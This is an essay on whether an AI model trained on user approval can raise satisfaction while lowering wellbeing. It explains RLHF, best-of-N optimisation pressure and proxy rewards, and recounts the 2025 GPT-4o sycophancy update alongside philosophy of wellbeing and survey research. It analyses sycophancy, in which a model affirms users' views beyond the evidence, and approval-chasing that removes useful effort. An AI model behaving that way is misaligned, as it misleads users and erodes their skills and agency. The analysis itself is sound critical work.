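# Can an AI that maximises measured satisfaction leave people worse off?

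## What does it mean to optimise wellbeing, and what is friction?

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on people's approval. Users press a thumbs-up, paid raters pick the better of two replies, and developers adjust the system to produce more of what people liked. This mostly works, because people are fairly good judges of whether an answer helped them. But a system could keep winning approval while its users end up with less skill, fewer real choices or weaker friendships.

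Suppose an assistant earns reward whenever its users are content. One user, Nadia, has fallen out with a friend over a loan and dreads the conversation. The assistant writes a tactful message for her, and she gives it four stars. Some months later, after another quarrel, it writes one that suits her better, and she gives it five. Her ratings keep rising, but in two years she has not once had to put a grievance into her own words or stay on the phone while her friend responded.

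Clinical psychology gives a reason to expect trouble here. *Social friction vs. cognitive efficiency* applies the idea of a "safety behaviour" to learners who turn to AI to escape a human teacher's criticism. Avoiding the criticism brings immediate relief, but the learners never find out that they can bear it, so they stay afraid. This extends a theory of anxiety to a new setting, however, and Nadia's story can also be read differently, because without the assistant she might have said nothing and lost the friend.

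### Three accounts of wellbeing

Whether Nadia is worse off depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers call wellbeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes three kinds of theory. Hedonists say wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists say it is getting what one wants, and more careful versions give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or to desires one would still have if fully informed about the alternatives. Objective-list theorists say certain things, usually including friendship and knowledge, are good for people in a way that neither pleasure nor satisfied desire fully explains.

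An objective-list theorist can most easily find a loss in Nadia's case, since her friendship may have become shallower whatever she feels about it. A desire theorist would ask whether she wishes to be someone who can say hard things to a friend, or only wishes the quarrel were over. A hedonist can find a loss too, because hedonism counts pleasure and pain over a whole life, and a long run of small reliefs may add up to less than one close friendship would have given her. But a hedonist cannot accept that Nadia's life might feel better from beginning to end and still be worse for her. Philosophers test that possibility with the "experience machine", an imagined device that supplies any experience a person likes.

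On all three accounts, then, a person can give high ratings without having a good life, so nobody has to decide which account is right before taking the problem seriously. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call on AI companies to offer a mode built for long-term wellbeing, and they decline to commit to any one doctrine of wellbeing. Even if Nadia is worse off, that doesn't determine what anyone may do about it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person can hold a very demanding view of wellbeing and still oppose all paternalistic interference.

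### What a system can record

Engineers cannot directly measure wellbeing as any of these theories defines it, so they rely on measured satisfaction, meaning some recorded signal that a person is content. The available signals differ a good deal.

| Signal | What it consists of | What Nadia's record might show |
|---|---|---|
| Life-satisfaction survey | An occasional answer to a question about life as a whole | A slow decline, with nothing to tie it to the messages |
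| Momentary mood | A report of how she feels right now | Relief each time she presses send |
| Rating of a single reply | A thumbs-up, a star score, or a choice between two drafts | Steady improvement |
| Absence of complaint | No thumbs-down, no cancelled subscription | Nothing, which counts as success |

The signals that best reflect how a person's whole life is going are also the slowest and most expensive to collect. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* notes that any company can count the minutes a person spends on its site, but the quality of that person's relationships is hard to measure from inside one app. Companies therefore measure wellbeing less and use it less to guide their products. Anderson and colleagues add that training needs frequent feedback that developers can attach to a particular reply, while an outcome like reduced regret appears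 weeks later and is hard to separate from the effects of everything else in the person's life.

Economists faced a similar difficulty much earlier. They could not observe pleasure directly, so many came to treat wellbeing as the satisfaction of preferences, which they could infer from choices. A rater's choice between two replies also serves as evidence of preferences, but it is narrow because the rater judges only the text, before anyone has acted on it.

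A lack of complaints is even weaker evidence. OpenAI observes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That seems right, but the absence of a thumbs-down doesn't mean that nothing did. A user who never complains may be content, or may have stopped expecting anything better.

### From a rating to an assistant

The standard method for using human approval to shape an AI's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps.

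1. Developers start with a language model that can only continue a piece of text, and train it on example questions and answers until it responds to requests.
2. They show people several replies to the same request and ask which is better. From many such choices they train a preference model (engineers usually say "reward model"), which takes a request and a reply and returns a single number.
3. The assistant writes replies to fresh requests, the preference model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

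The number in the second step has an exact meaning. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes as widely used, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is A's score minus B's score. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means that about 88% of people would choose A. Training consists of finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

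Nadia could receive one of two replies. Reply A is a finished message. Reply B asks what she most wants her friend to understand and suggests that she telephone. If three in four raters choose A, the preference model fits their choices best by scoring A about 1.1 points higher than B (the natural logarithm of 3). At this stage, the size of the gap still reflects the minority who chose B.

It does not last long once a system searches for high scores. The simplest way to use a preference model is to have the assistant write N replies and send only the one that scores best. As *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* explains, N then controls the optimisation pressure, which is how hard the system searches for outcomes that score well. Suppose each reply the assistant writes is equally likely to be a finished message or a reply like B, and every finished message outscores every reply like B. With N =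 1, Nadia gets a finished message half the time. With N = 2, she gets one three times in four, which happens to match the share of raters who preferred one. With N = 8, she gets one 255 times in 256, so almost no user sees a reply like B, even though a quarter of the raters preferred that kind. Reinforcement learning can push in the same direction by changing the assistant itself, and developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

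Nobody in this process looks at what happened between Nadia and her friend. The rater's choice is used as a substitute for what is good for Nadia, and the preference model's prediction then replaces that choice. Lambert calls the resulting reward "at best a proxy objective". A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the goal it should track.

RLHF is now only one part of how companies train assistants. Much recent progress comes from rewarding answers that a program can check, such as a solution to a mathematics problem. But no program can check whether a message was the right one to send to a friend, so human approval still shapes how assistants handle the parts of life where approval and benefit are most likely to differ.

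Companies also combine several signals, and changing the mix can change how a model behaves. OpenAI says the signals it considers include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic: it affirmed users' views and plans beyond what the evidence warranted. The small group of users who tried it before launch had seemed to like it. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check, and it began withdrawing the update within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, so the target was still satisfaction, measured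 over a longer period.

### Four kinds of friction

Friction is the effort, delay, disagreement or discomfort between wanting something and having it. *Against frictionless AI* similarly defines it as the experience of difficulty in pursuing a goal. The word covers very different things, and Nadia's message to her friend involves four of them.

Some of it is drudgery, such as looking up the date of the loan and correcting the spelling. She gains nothing from this work, so an assistant that takes it over clearly helps her.

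Some effort builds skill. Nadia has to work out what she is angry about and how to say it in a way her friend can take in. If she does this a few times, she will probably get better at it. The benefit comes from working this out rather than from typing, so a clumsier program would not provide it. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), 24 people wrote with a chatbot that put six different obstacles in their way. The obstacles consistently made people feel that the writing was more their own, but also made the task consistently longer and more laborious. The effects on memory varied from one obstacle to another.

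Disagreement with other people is different, because the friend has her own account of the loan. The commentary *In defense of social friction* (2026) warns that sycophantic AI distorts people's social judgments and behaviour. Some friction of this sort is useful in workplaces. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) cites research in which teams whose members felt safe to voice dissent were healthier and performed better. Those findings concern conflict about a task, under the right conditions, so they don't show that quarrels are good in general.

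The last kind of friction is the burden of deciding. Nadia could bring up the money, let the matter go, or let the friendship lapse. Choosing is tiring, and people often have good reason to hand small choices to someone else. But this choice is part of her agency, which is her capacity to form her own aims, choose among real options and act on the choice. A polished draft makes part of the decision for her, because it skips the question of whether to send a message at all.

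Useful difficulty is friction that produces something the person values, rather than pain that merely accompanies it. Anderson and colleagues give two examples of discomfort that can contribute to wellbeing: a woman in labour and an athlete straining for a personal record. Strictly, only the athlete's strain fits this definition, because the athlete couldn't set the record if a machine lifted the weight. Pain relief can take away much of the pain of labour, and the mother will still have her child.

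The same obstacle can also be useful to one person and worthless to another. *Drag or Traction* (2026) followed designers who used AI to generate ideas under deliberately awkward conditions. One designer, who already avoided copying whole ideas, treated the delays as time to think and was most engaged when the output was ambiguous. Another found the conditions only a waste of effort. An outsider who wants to preserve useful difficulty therefore has to know something about the person, which is why the charge of paternalism has force.

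A star rating doesn't record these distinctions. A spelling mistake and an unwelcome question can each lower a rating by a star, so training on ratings may remove both.

### Where the worry comes from

Novelists described this problem before engineers did. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), a world government conditions its citizens to like the lives they get, and supplies a drug called soma for any unhappiness that remains. An outsider known as the Savage objects that "nothing costs enough here". Mustapha Mond, one of the world's Controllers, replies that the Savage is claiming the right to be unhappy, and lists what comes with it: hunger, cancer, typhoid and constant fear of tomorrow. The Savage claims them all. Few readers would go that far, and Mond's list makes a strong case against difficulty, because most of what his society abolished was worth abolishing.

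In Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands", machines take on the task. Small black robots arrive in an American town under a directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They work for free, take over every job, forbid anything risky, and operate on the brains of people who resist so that they too can be happy. At the end, the main character sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do. Williamson later traced the feeling behind the story to a remote ranch in Mexico, where his mother kept him in a crib too long because she was afraid of scorpions and mountain lions, though he granted that there were scorpions on the mud floor.

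### What the argument needs

Stories establish that the outcome is imaginable. The claim that a real system could bring it about, by removing difficulty from people's lives, rests on three links:

1. Satisfaction is not all of wellbeing. A life can get worse in ways that the recorded signal misses.
2. Optimisation widens the gap. A measure that tracks wellbeing tolerably in ordinary use may stop tracking it once a system searches hard for whatever scores highest, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.
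3. Part of what people lose comes from friction. Some skills, relationships and choices depend on difficulty that a satisfaction-maximising system would remove.

People dispute each link in this argument for different reasons. Some think good satisfaction surveys capture nearly everything that matters. An engineer may accept that surveys miss a lot but reply that developers can stop optimising before the gap between satisfaction and wellbeing grows. Others will say that nearly all friction is drudgery, and that an assistant that removes it frees Nadia for harder things she chooses herself. If they are right, a system that maximised her satisfaction might still harm her, for instance by flattering her into a bad decision, but putting difficulty back into her life would not be the solution.

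## Can someone be worse off while feeling satisfied?

Suppose Nadia's assistant made her feel better in every year of her life than she would have felt without it. Even a perfect record of her feelings would then show no harm. Philosophers have long argued over whether something could still have gone wrong for someone in her position, and since the 1970s they have mostly used a thought experiment called the experience machine to do so.

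### The machine and the argument

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asked readers to imagine neuropsychologists who can make a person feel they are writing a great novel or making a friend while they float in a tank. Customers choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and they believe the experiences are real while inside. Others can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after them.

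Nozick expected most readers to refuse and gave three reasons. People want to do things, not only to experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in a tank is not brave, kind or anything else. They also want contact with a reality deeper than one that people have built. Nozick then added a "transformation machine", which would turn customers into whatever sort of person they wished to be, and a "result machine", which would produce in the world any result they would have produced themselves. He found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about all these machines. The result machine is the closest to Nadia's assistant because neither involves an illusion. The message is real, and so is the friend who reads it.

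As an argument about wellbeing, the case runs roughly like this:

1. If only experiences affect wellbeing, a person who plugs into a machine with better experiences gets a better life.
2. Most reasonable people would refuse, even when they set aside their duties to others and assume that the machine works.
3. The best explanation for their refusal is that living in reality matters to them for its own sake.
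4. The best explanation for its mattering to so many people is that it really is good for them.
5. So experiences are not all that affects wellbeing.

The argument from what people value to what is good for them is only an inference to the best explanation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that most people also value wealth, but that someone indifferent to it isn't necessarily mistaken.

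If the argument works, it refutes hedonism and every other theory on which only how a life seems from the inside matters, including the theory that wellbeing consists in *believing* that one's desires have come true. Pleasure could still be good, and could even be the most important good. Nozick had no objection to a short visit to the machine, and he ruled out comparisons with lives of torture. But on this argument, even a perfect lifelong measure of how someone feels would leave out part of how well their life is going.

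### Would people refuse?

For decades philosophers assumed that people would refuse to enter the machine. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student, reversed the case by telling undergraduates that they had been living in a machine all along because of a mistake, and asking whether they wanted to leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, some students were told nothing about their real lives, some were told that they were in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

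In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), the philosopher Dan Weijers gave first-year students Nozick's original thought experiment, then wrote a version meant to remove its distractions. In the new version, a stranger named Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and that nearly all his best times were in the machine. Respondents say what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, also used Boris but made his two possible futures equally happy. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, asked American adults online about a personal machine, and told some of them that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

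| Case | Respondents | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original (Weijers) | 79 students | 84% |
| Already inside, real life not described (De Brigard) | 24 students | 54% |
| Already inside, really in prison (De Brigard) | 24 students | 13% |
| Already inside, really rich in Monaco (De Brigard) | 24 students | 50% |
| Boris, machine far more enjoyable (Weijers) | About 80 students | 45% |
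| Boris, both lives equally happy (Rowland) | 81 adults online | 90% |
| Personal machine (Weijers) | 140 adults online | 58% |
| Personal machine, family and friends already in theirs (Weijers) | 101 adults online | 32% |

De Brigard attributed these answers to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. On this view, people refuse to enter the machine for the same reason they refuse to leave it. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, made the same case using a standard check for the bias, which is to swap which option counts as the status quo and see whether people's preferences swap too.

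The students' preferences reversed only partly. If they had cared only about keeping the life they knew, almost none should have left it for a reality they had heard nothing about, but about half did. The sample was also tiny, and with 24 people, a result of 54% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 35% to 72%. De Brigard never gave the same students Nozick's original scenario for comparison.

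Weijers's figures allow a better estimate of the bias. Moving from Nozick's case to Boris's raised the share favouring the machine by about 40 percentage points. Removing irrelevant details accounted for 16 of those points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and splitting Boris's past evenly between machine and reality for another 12. The even split weakens attachment to the status quo, and choosing for a stranger may do so too, so the bias could explain up to 24 of the 40 points.

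Some of what looks like bias may be loyalty, as Weijers came to suspect. When respondents learned that their family and friends had gone into machines of their own, support for staying in reality fell from 58% to 32%. Refusing to give up people you love for better company isn't an error of reasoning. The refusals therefore seem to be evidence that many people care less about reality in general than about particular people in it.

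In Rowland's study, 73 of 81 people picked the real life when it was no less pleasant, but this may be weaker evidence against hedonism than it looks. The form had no option for "equally good", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that anyone with even a slight doubt about hedonism should choose reality when doing so involves no loss of pleasure. Rowland replies that people also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. That answers the first objection but not the second. The study does show that the responses to the two Boris cases are compatible. Many people may believe that reality is good for us but that a large enough gain in pleasure outweighs it, which would also explain why so few of De Brigard's students chose prison.

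An experiment without any machine points the same way. Participants chose on behalf of a man called Alex, who wanted two economics books with the authors' original handwritten notes. They could give up part of a cash bonus meant for Alex to get him those books instead of the same books with indistinguishable fake notes, including when he would never find out (AEA RCT Registry, 2023). Arrieta Zefferino reports in *What You Don't Know May Hurt You* that 42% treated Alex's welfare as independent of what he believed, 29% cared about both the facts and his beliefs, and 22% cared only about his beliefs. Status quo bias can't explain these results because nobody had a familiar life to lose, though some participants may have disliked taking part in a deception.

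De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still holds that status quo bias and risk aversion undermine Nozick's reading. Lin (2016), in *How To Use the Experience Machine*, holds more moderately that the case gives some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't settle the matter, and the experiments fit his view better. The 84% figure greatly overstates how much people value reality, but a preference for reality remains in most of the fairer tests.

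### What hedonists say

A hedonist can accept all these results and explain them another way. People who keep their friends, finish what they start and see their situation accurately usually get more pleasure over a lifetime than people who don't. Through experience, people learn to want these things without calculating, and in time they want them for their own sake. Nozick's thought experiment stipulates that pleasure in the machine doesn't depend on reality, but the learned desires remain, just as people step back from a glass floor even when they know it will hold.

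According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matthew Silverstein argued that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire to stay out of the experience machine. In *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006), Roger Crisp traced the high value people put on accomplishment to the unreflective social practices of distant ancestors. If either is right, people would be just as sure that achievement and truth matter in themselves even if that were false, so their certainty is poor evidence that it's true.

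Hedonists also have a positive argument for their view. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble bases it on the "experience requirement", which says that a thing can benefit or harm someone only if it affects their experience. If a stranger on another continent admires your work for years and then stops, and you never hear about either, it would be odd to say that your life got worse when they stopped.

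Bramble also distinguishes having a pleasure from being aware of it, and thinks variety among pleasures matters. So a hedonist has another reason to discount Nadia's long run of small reliefs, which are much alike. People who pursue friendship only for the pleasure tend to get less pleasure from it, so a hedonist may well tell Nadia to pick up the phone.

The explanation counts against too many beliefs, because evolution and upbringing also shaped the conviction that pleasure is good. Hedonists reply that pleasure is a special case, because a person who feels it knows directly that it is good. Their opponents say something similar about love. In 1989, Nozick described a man whose friends only pretend to admire him and whose wife secretly has affairs. This man enjoys his life because he thinks the admiration and fidelity are real, so by his own standards he is missing what he wanted. Hedonists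 can say that he only thinks he wanted it, but then they are overruling him about his own life, which they often accuse other theorists of doing.

### Contentment with little

Desire theorists, who hold that a life goes well when the person's desires are fulfilled, can explain most of these cases. The deceived husband is worse off because he wants his wife to be faithful and she isn't. Most people want to live in reality, so the experience machine would frustrate that desire. The minority who want to plug in are a problem for the theory, because a plain desire theory implies that the machine is the best place for them.

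The harder problem arises when people stop wanting what they cannot have. The political theorist Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster was concerned with changes in desire that happen without a person's awareness, not deliberate ones, as when a runner with a ruined knee takes up swimming and comes to love it. The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. People in lasting hardship often learn to enjoy small mercies and drop hopes that would only hurt them, so a count of satisfied desires doesn't show how little they have.

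The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes such a person in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Jayamma, a woman in the Indian state of Kerala, carried bricks at a kiln for much of her life. The women there did the heavy carrying, but they were paid less than the men and could not be promoted. Jayamma did not protest, because she thought this was just how things were.

As a simplified example, suppose Jayamma once wanted four things: steady work, food for her family, a house and a promotion. She has the first three. If wellbeing is the share of her desires that are satisfied, hers is 75%. Once she stops wanting the promotion, it rises to 100%, even though her daily life hasn't changed. A theorist could instead count only the number of satisfied desires, which is three both before and after. Giving up would then no longer count as progress, but the count still wouldn't show that anything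 is missing from her life at the kiln.

The usual solution is to count only fully informed desires. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that philosophers and economists can justifiably rely on such theories, while accepting that the theories face serious conceptual and practical difficulties. Jayamma's case illustrates one of these difficulties. She already knows that the men earn more, but she has never experienced a workplace where she could expect the same pay. A woman who had grown up with that expectation would differ from her in many other ways, so someone has to decide which hypothetical version of Jayamma's desires to count.

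Another repair is to assess the change in desires itself. The forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses views on which it is good to satisfy the desires people have, but creating new desires in order to satisfy them does no good in itself. On such a view, replacing Jayamma's hope of promotion with a liking for tea does not benefit her. This repair helps when there was an earlier desire to compare with, but much less if she never hoped for promotion. The same problem would arise with a system that shapes people's wants from childhood.

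Nussbaum concludes that desires are the wrong measure, and judges a life partly by what the person can actually do and be. That standard makes the kiln easy to judge, but it also lets an outsider overrule a woman who says she is content, and the outsider may have misread her. A worker who complains can lose her place, so Jayamma's silence could be good judgment. Offering her the promotion at no risk would help show whether she is content or just being careful, though someone who gave up long ago may also turn it down.

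### Does difficulty itself have value?

So far the supposed losses have been of truth, or of things people stopped hoping for. Nadia's case also involves effort. Hedonists and desire theorists don't have to give effort any value of its own, but the philosopher Gwen Bradford does. In *Achievement* (2015), Bradford says that every achievement has a process and a product. The process must be difficult, meaning it takes a good deal of effort, and the person must bring about the product competently, through some understanding of what they are doing. Winning the lottery therefore doesn't count as an achievement.

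On Bradford's view, then, difficulty is part of what makes an achievement valuable. She gives the perfectionist reason that it is good to exercise characteristic human capacities well, including the will and reason. Strenuous effort exercises the will, and competence exercises reason. This supports a conclusion about wellbeing only if exercising these capacities is also good *for the person who does it*, which a hedonist will deny.

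Bradford's account concerns what is valuable in making something, so a great thing that came easily isn't necessarily a counterexample. Paul McCartney said that the tune of "Yesterday" came to him in a dream. Few listeners think less of the tune for that, but they are admiring the result rather than how he made it. The dream seems more like luck, whereas writing the words, which took him many months, was an achievement in the ordinary sense. A virtuoso who plays a difficult piece without strain is a harder case. A defender can count the years of practice as part of the process, which works for most musicians. But the account implies that a true prodigy who never had to struggle achieves less than a plodder who gives the same performance. Some people will accept that, but it doesn't fit well with how audiences respond to talent.

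Pointless labour raises the opposite problem. Moving a heap of sand across a yard with tweezers, one grain at a time, takes enormous willpower. Bradford allows that an achievement can be valuable even when its product is worthless. That seems right for climbing a mountain, since the climber only comes down again, but it implies that moving the sand should have some value too. Perhaps it does have a little, but only a little, because the task uses the will and hardly any reason, and the week it takes could have gone to something better.

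In a more troubling variation, Nadia ties weights to her fingers before typing to her friend. The message takes more effort, but it is hard to believe that sending it becomes a better thing to have done. Yet climbers who reach the top of Everest without bottled oxygen do seem to have achieved more than those who use it. The difference may be that thin air is part of the challenge of climbing high mountains, while weighted fingers have nothing to do with being honest with a friend. If so, difficulty adds value only when it is part of what the person is trying to do well. Read this way, Bradford's account supports leaving Nadia to work out what she is angry about, but it doesn't support making her look up the date of the loan.

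### A satisfied life without challenge

In a hypothetical case, Nadia is seventy, and her AI assistant has made her life easier for forty years. Nobody has deceived her, her friendships are warm although nothing has ever tested them, and she says sincerely that her life has gone well.

A simple hedonist would say Nadia is worse off only if another life would have felt better overall. A hedonist who follows Bramble would also ask whether her pleasures were varied, and might find that they were much the same from year to year.

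For a desire theorist, whether she is worse off still depends on whether she wanted to be someone who could face a quarrel. If she never did, she is no worse off. But if she wanted it at twenty and had stopped by thirty, the desire theorist has to say whether the earlier desire still counts, which raises the problem of adaptive preferences again.

Objective-list theorists disagree about Nadia. On a list that includes friendship and knowledge but not achievement, her life may rate nearly as high as possible, provided her friendships are as deep as they feel. Theorists who also list achievement would say she has missed one of the main goods of a human life. A perfectionist like Bradford would agree, even if no other life open to her would have been happier.

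The view that she has lost nothing is worth taking seriously. Most people never accomplish anything remarkable, and their families don't regret that when they die. We don't usually pity someone with a secure job, a happy marriage and an easy temper for having had too little to overcome. Those who do feel pity may be judging her life by what they needed in their own, or may have come to prize struggle because they couldn't avoid it, which would be an adaptive preference too.

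Someone can think that Nadia missed a real good without concluding that she is worse off overall. Whether she is depends on how much that good matters compared with forty years of feeling well. The people who chose the real life for Boris when he would lose nothing by it, but the machine when reality would have meant losing most of his pleasure, may have been making that comparison. By their standard, Nadia could have lost something of value and still be better off overall.

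## What do reports of satisfaction leave out?

People also weigh happiness against other goods in ordinary life, for instance when they take a better-paid job even though they will sleep less. Economists have used such decisions to check how much of what people want shows up in satisfaction surveys. A great deal does, but part of what the surveys leave out is close to what Nadia may have lost.

### What people choose over happiness

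In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues asked 2,699 people in the United States to compare pairs of options. The respondents came from three groups: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, students at Cornell University and a national sample reached by telephone. One pair compared a job paying $80,000 a year that allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night with a job paying $140,000 that had unusual hours and allowed about 6. Most respondents said which option would make them happier, or more satisfied with life, and also which one they would choose.

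The two answers matched 83% of the time. Most of the mismatches went in one direction, whereas careless slips should have gone in both about equally. The table gives some results for the Cornell students and excludes those who expected no difference in happiness.

| Choice | Same option for both | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
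| An apple or an orange | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Visiting family or saving the airfare | 83% | 12% | 5% |
| More sleep or more income | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| A sociable college or a highly selective one | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 62% | 35% | 3% |

Expected happiness was an excellent guide to which fruit a student would take and a much poorer guide to which career.

The researchers had the students compare the options on eleven other aspects of life. Expected happiness was still by far the best single predictor of their choices. It accounted for 38% of the variation, and adding all eleven other aspects raised that only to 41%. For the career question, though, adding them raised the figure from 24% to 37%. The aspects that added most overall were a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. Control over one's life is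 a large part of agency, so a system that maximised expected happiness would give too little weight to something these students cared about.

The students may have been choosing badly. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and colleagues interpret similar mismatches as mistakes, in which people give too much weight to things like salary and too little to how they will feel. Only 7% of the Cornell students said any mismatches in their own answers were mistakes, but 23% thought they would regret them. Money also accounted for some of the mismatches. In all seven scenarios that offered more of it, people favoured it more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. So purpose and agency aren't all that reports of satisfaction leave out. The choices were also all hypothetical.

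Choices can mislead about welfare in other ways. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* describes a woman, Norma, who splits a sum of money equally because she would feel responsible for any other division, but who would prefer that someone else gave her all of it. Anyone who inferred her welfare from her choice would get it wrong. A mismatch between choice and happiness alone therefore doesn't show which is the better guide to welfare.

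### What people would trade

A larger survey, *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012), compiled 136 aspects of wellbeing from philosophy, psychology and economics, then asked about 4,600 American adults to choose between pairs of imaginary options. One option might offer somewhat more freedom of choice and the other somewhat less stress. A computer picked the aspects and the size of each difference at random, which let the researchers estimate how much weight people gave each aspect.

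Of 108 aspects of respondents' own lives, the overall wellbeing of "you and your family" ranked first. Health ranked third, being a good person who lives by one's own values fourth, freedom of choice ninth, and meaning tenth. Life satisfaction ranked eleventh, so life-satisfaction surveys measure something that ranked fairly high. Measures of mood did less well, since how much of the time a person feels happy ranked 31st and how happy they feel ranked 39th.

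The ranking is also some evidence against the view that people value difficulty. The enjoyment of "winning, competing, and facing challenges" came last of the 108 items. But that item mixes challenge with beating other people, and the researchers suspect that respondents answered partly according to the preferences they would like to have. Social status also ranked near the bottom, although it had helped explain the Cornell students' choices. And someone can want a skill without enjoying the struggle to get it. Still, these respondents gave almost no weight to the enjoyment of challenge, so a case for useful difficulty should rest on what the difficulty produces.

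### Satisfaction and meaning across countries

Meaning and life satisfaction ranked almost equally in that survey, but they don't always go together. In *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life*, Oishi and Diener (2014) used Gallup polls from 132 countries. People in rich countries were much more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries were more likely to find their lives meaningful. Religion explained part of the difference, even after the researchers allowed for education, fertility and individualism.

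The evidence is too weak to conclude that comfort makes life less meaningful. Psychologie Aktuell's *Residents of poorer nations find greater meaning in life* quotes Oishi as saying that Americans high in satisfaction are also high in meaning. This can be true even if people in poorer countries find more meaning on average. Suppose two people in a rich country rate their satisfaction 6 and 8 and their meaning 5 and 7, while two people in a poor country rate their satisfaction 3 and 5 and their meaning 7 and 9. Within each country the more satisfied person finds more meaning, even though the rich country has higher average satisfaction and lower average meaning.

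Rich and poor countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of hardship. People in a country that got richer and stayed religious might lose little meaning, and the word "meaning" may not have quite the same sense in every language. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life*, Oishi and Diener wanted to repeat the work with fuller measures of both meaning and religiosity. The study establishes only that satisfaction and meaning can diverge on a large scale, so a developer who records only satisfaction could miss a fall in meaning.

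### When the score stays flat

Suppose Nadia rates her life 7 out of 10 before she gets the assistant and 7 out of 10 ten years later. The assistant may still have harmed her, because people adapt to their circumstances. After a change for better or worse, their feelings often drift back towards where they started as their attention moves on and their expectations adjust. If Nadia's friendships thinned out in the second year, she might have been lonely in the third and used to it by the tenth. A survey in the third year would have recorded the drop, but if the friendships had faded slowly enough, her rating might never have fallen.

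Her standards may also have fallen. At thirty she compared her life with those of friends who phoned each other every night, and at forty she compares it with her own last few years, so a 7 now stands for less than it did. If only her standards have changed, she feels worse than she did at thirty and her score doesn't show it. This differs from a recovery in her feelings, after which a hedonist would say that the only harm was the lonely years.

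Reports of satisfaction can miss improvements in the same way. Frey and Stutzer (2008), in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, describe the "Easterlin paradox", in which income per person has risen dramatically in many countries while reported happiness has stayed roughly constant. Economists still dispute how general the pattern is. Benjamin and colleagues asked some of their students whether they would rather have been born in 1950 or 1990, and which would have made them happier. Most picked 1990 both times. Among the rest, more chose 1990 while expecting to be happier in 1950 than the reverse. So some people see progress that a happiness score would miss. But the students' median age was 21 and the survey took place around 2010, which means many were choosing the life they already had. The status quo bias that troubled the experience-machine studies could have affected their answers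 too.

Researchers can partly separate these explanations by surveying people often while a change is under way, or by asking them to rate their earlier life by their current standards, though memory is unreliable. Without such evidence, adaptation is too convenient an explanation, because it can account for any flat score, including Nadia's, even if the assistant did her no harm.

### Whether one person's seven equals another's

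Reports of satisfaction also leave out how much happier one person is than another. The answers "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy" only rank people. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that a ranking alone is almost never enough to tell which of two groups is happier on average.

Suppose Ann and Bea are both at 5 on some inner scale of happiness, while Carl is at 3 and Dan is at 6. The women average 5 and the men average 4.5. If the top of the scale is stretched so that Dan's 6 becomes a 10, everyone keeps the same place in the order, but the men now average 6.5, which is higher than the women's average. The survey answers fit both scales equally well.

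The same thing happens with large groups. Suppose happiness follows a bell curve in each group, with means m₁ and m₂ and variances (a measure of spread) v₁ and v₂. Group 1 has the higher mean and group 2 the wider spread. If a researcher replaces every happiness level h with e^(ch), the order of individuals stays the same, but each group's average becomes

e^(cm + c²v/2),

so the group with more spread gains more from the stretch. The ranking reverses once c is larger than

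2(m₁ − m₂) / (v₂ − v₁).

If the means are 1 and 0.8 and the variances are 1 and 1.4, the ranking reverses when c is just above 1. Happiness in each group is then still less skewed than incomes are in the United States. A reversal is possible unless the two groups' spreads are exactly equal. If the group with the higher mean also has the wider spread, stretching the bottom of the scale reverses the ranking.

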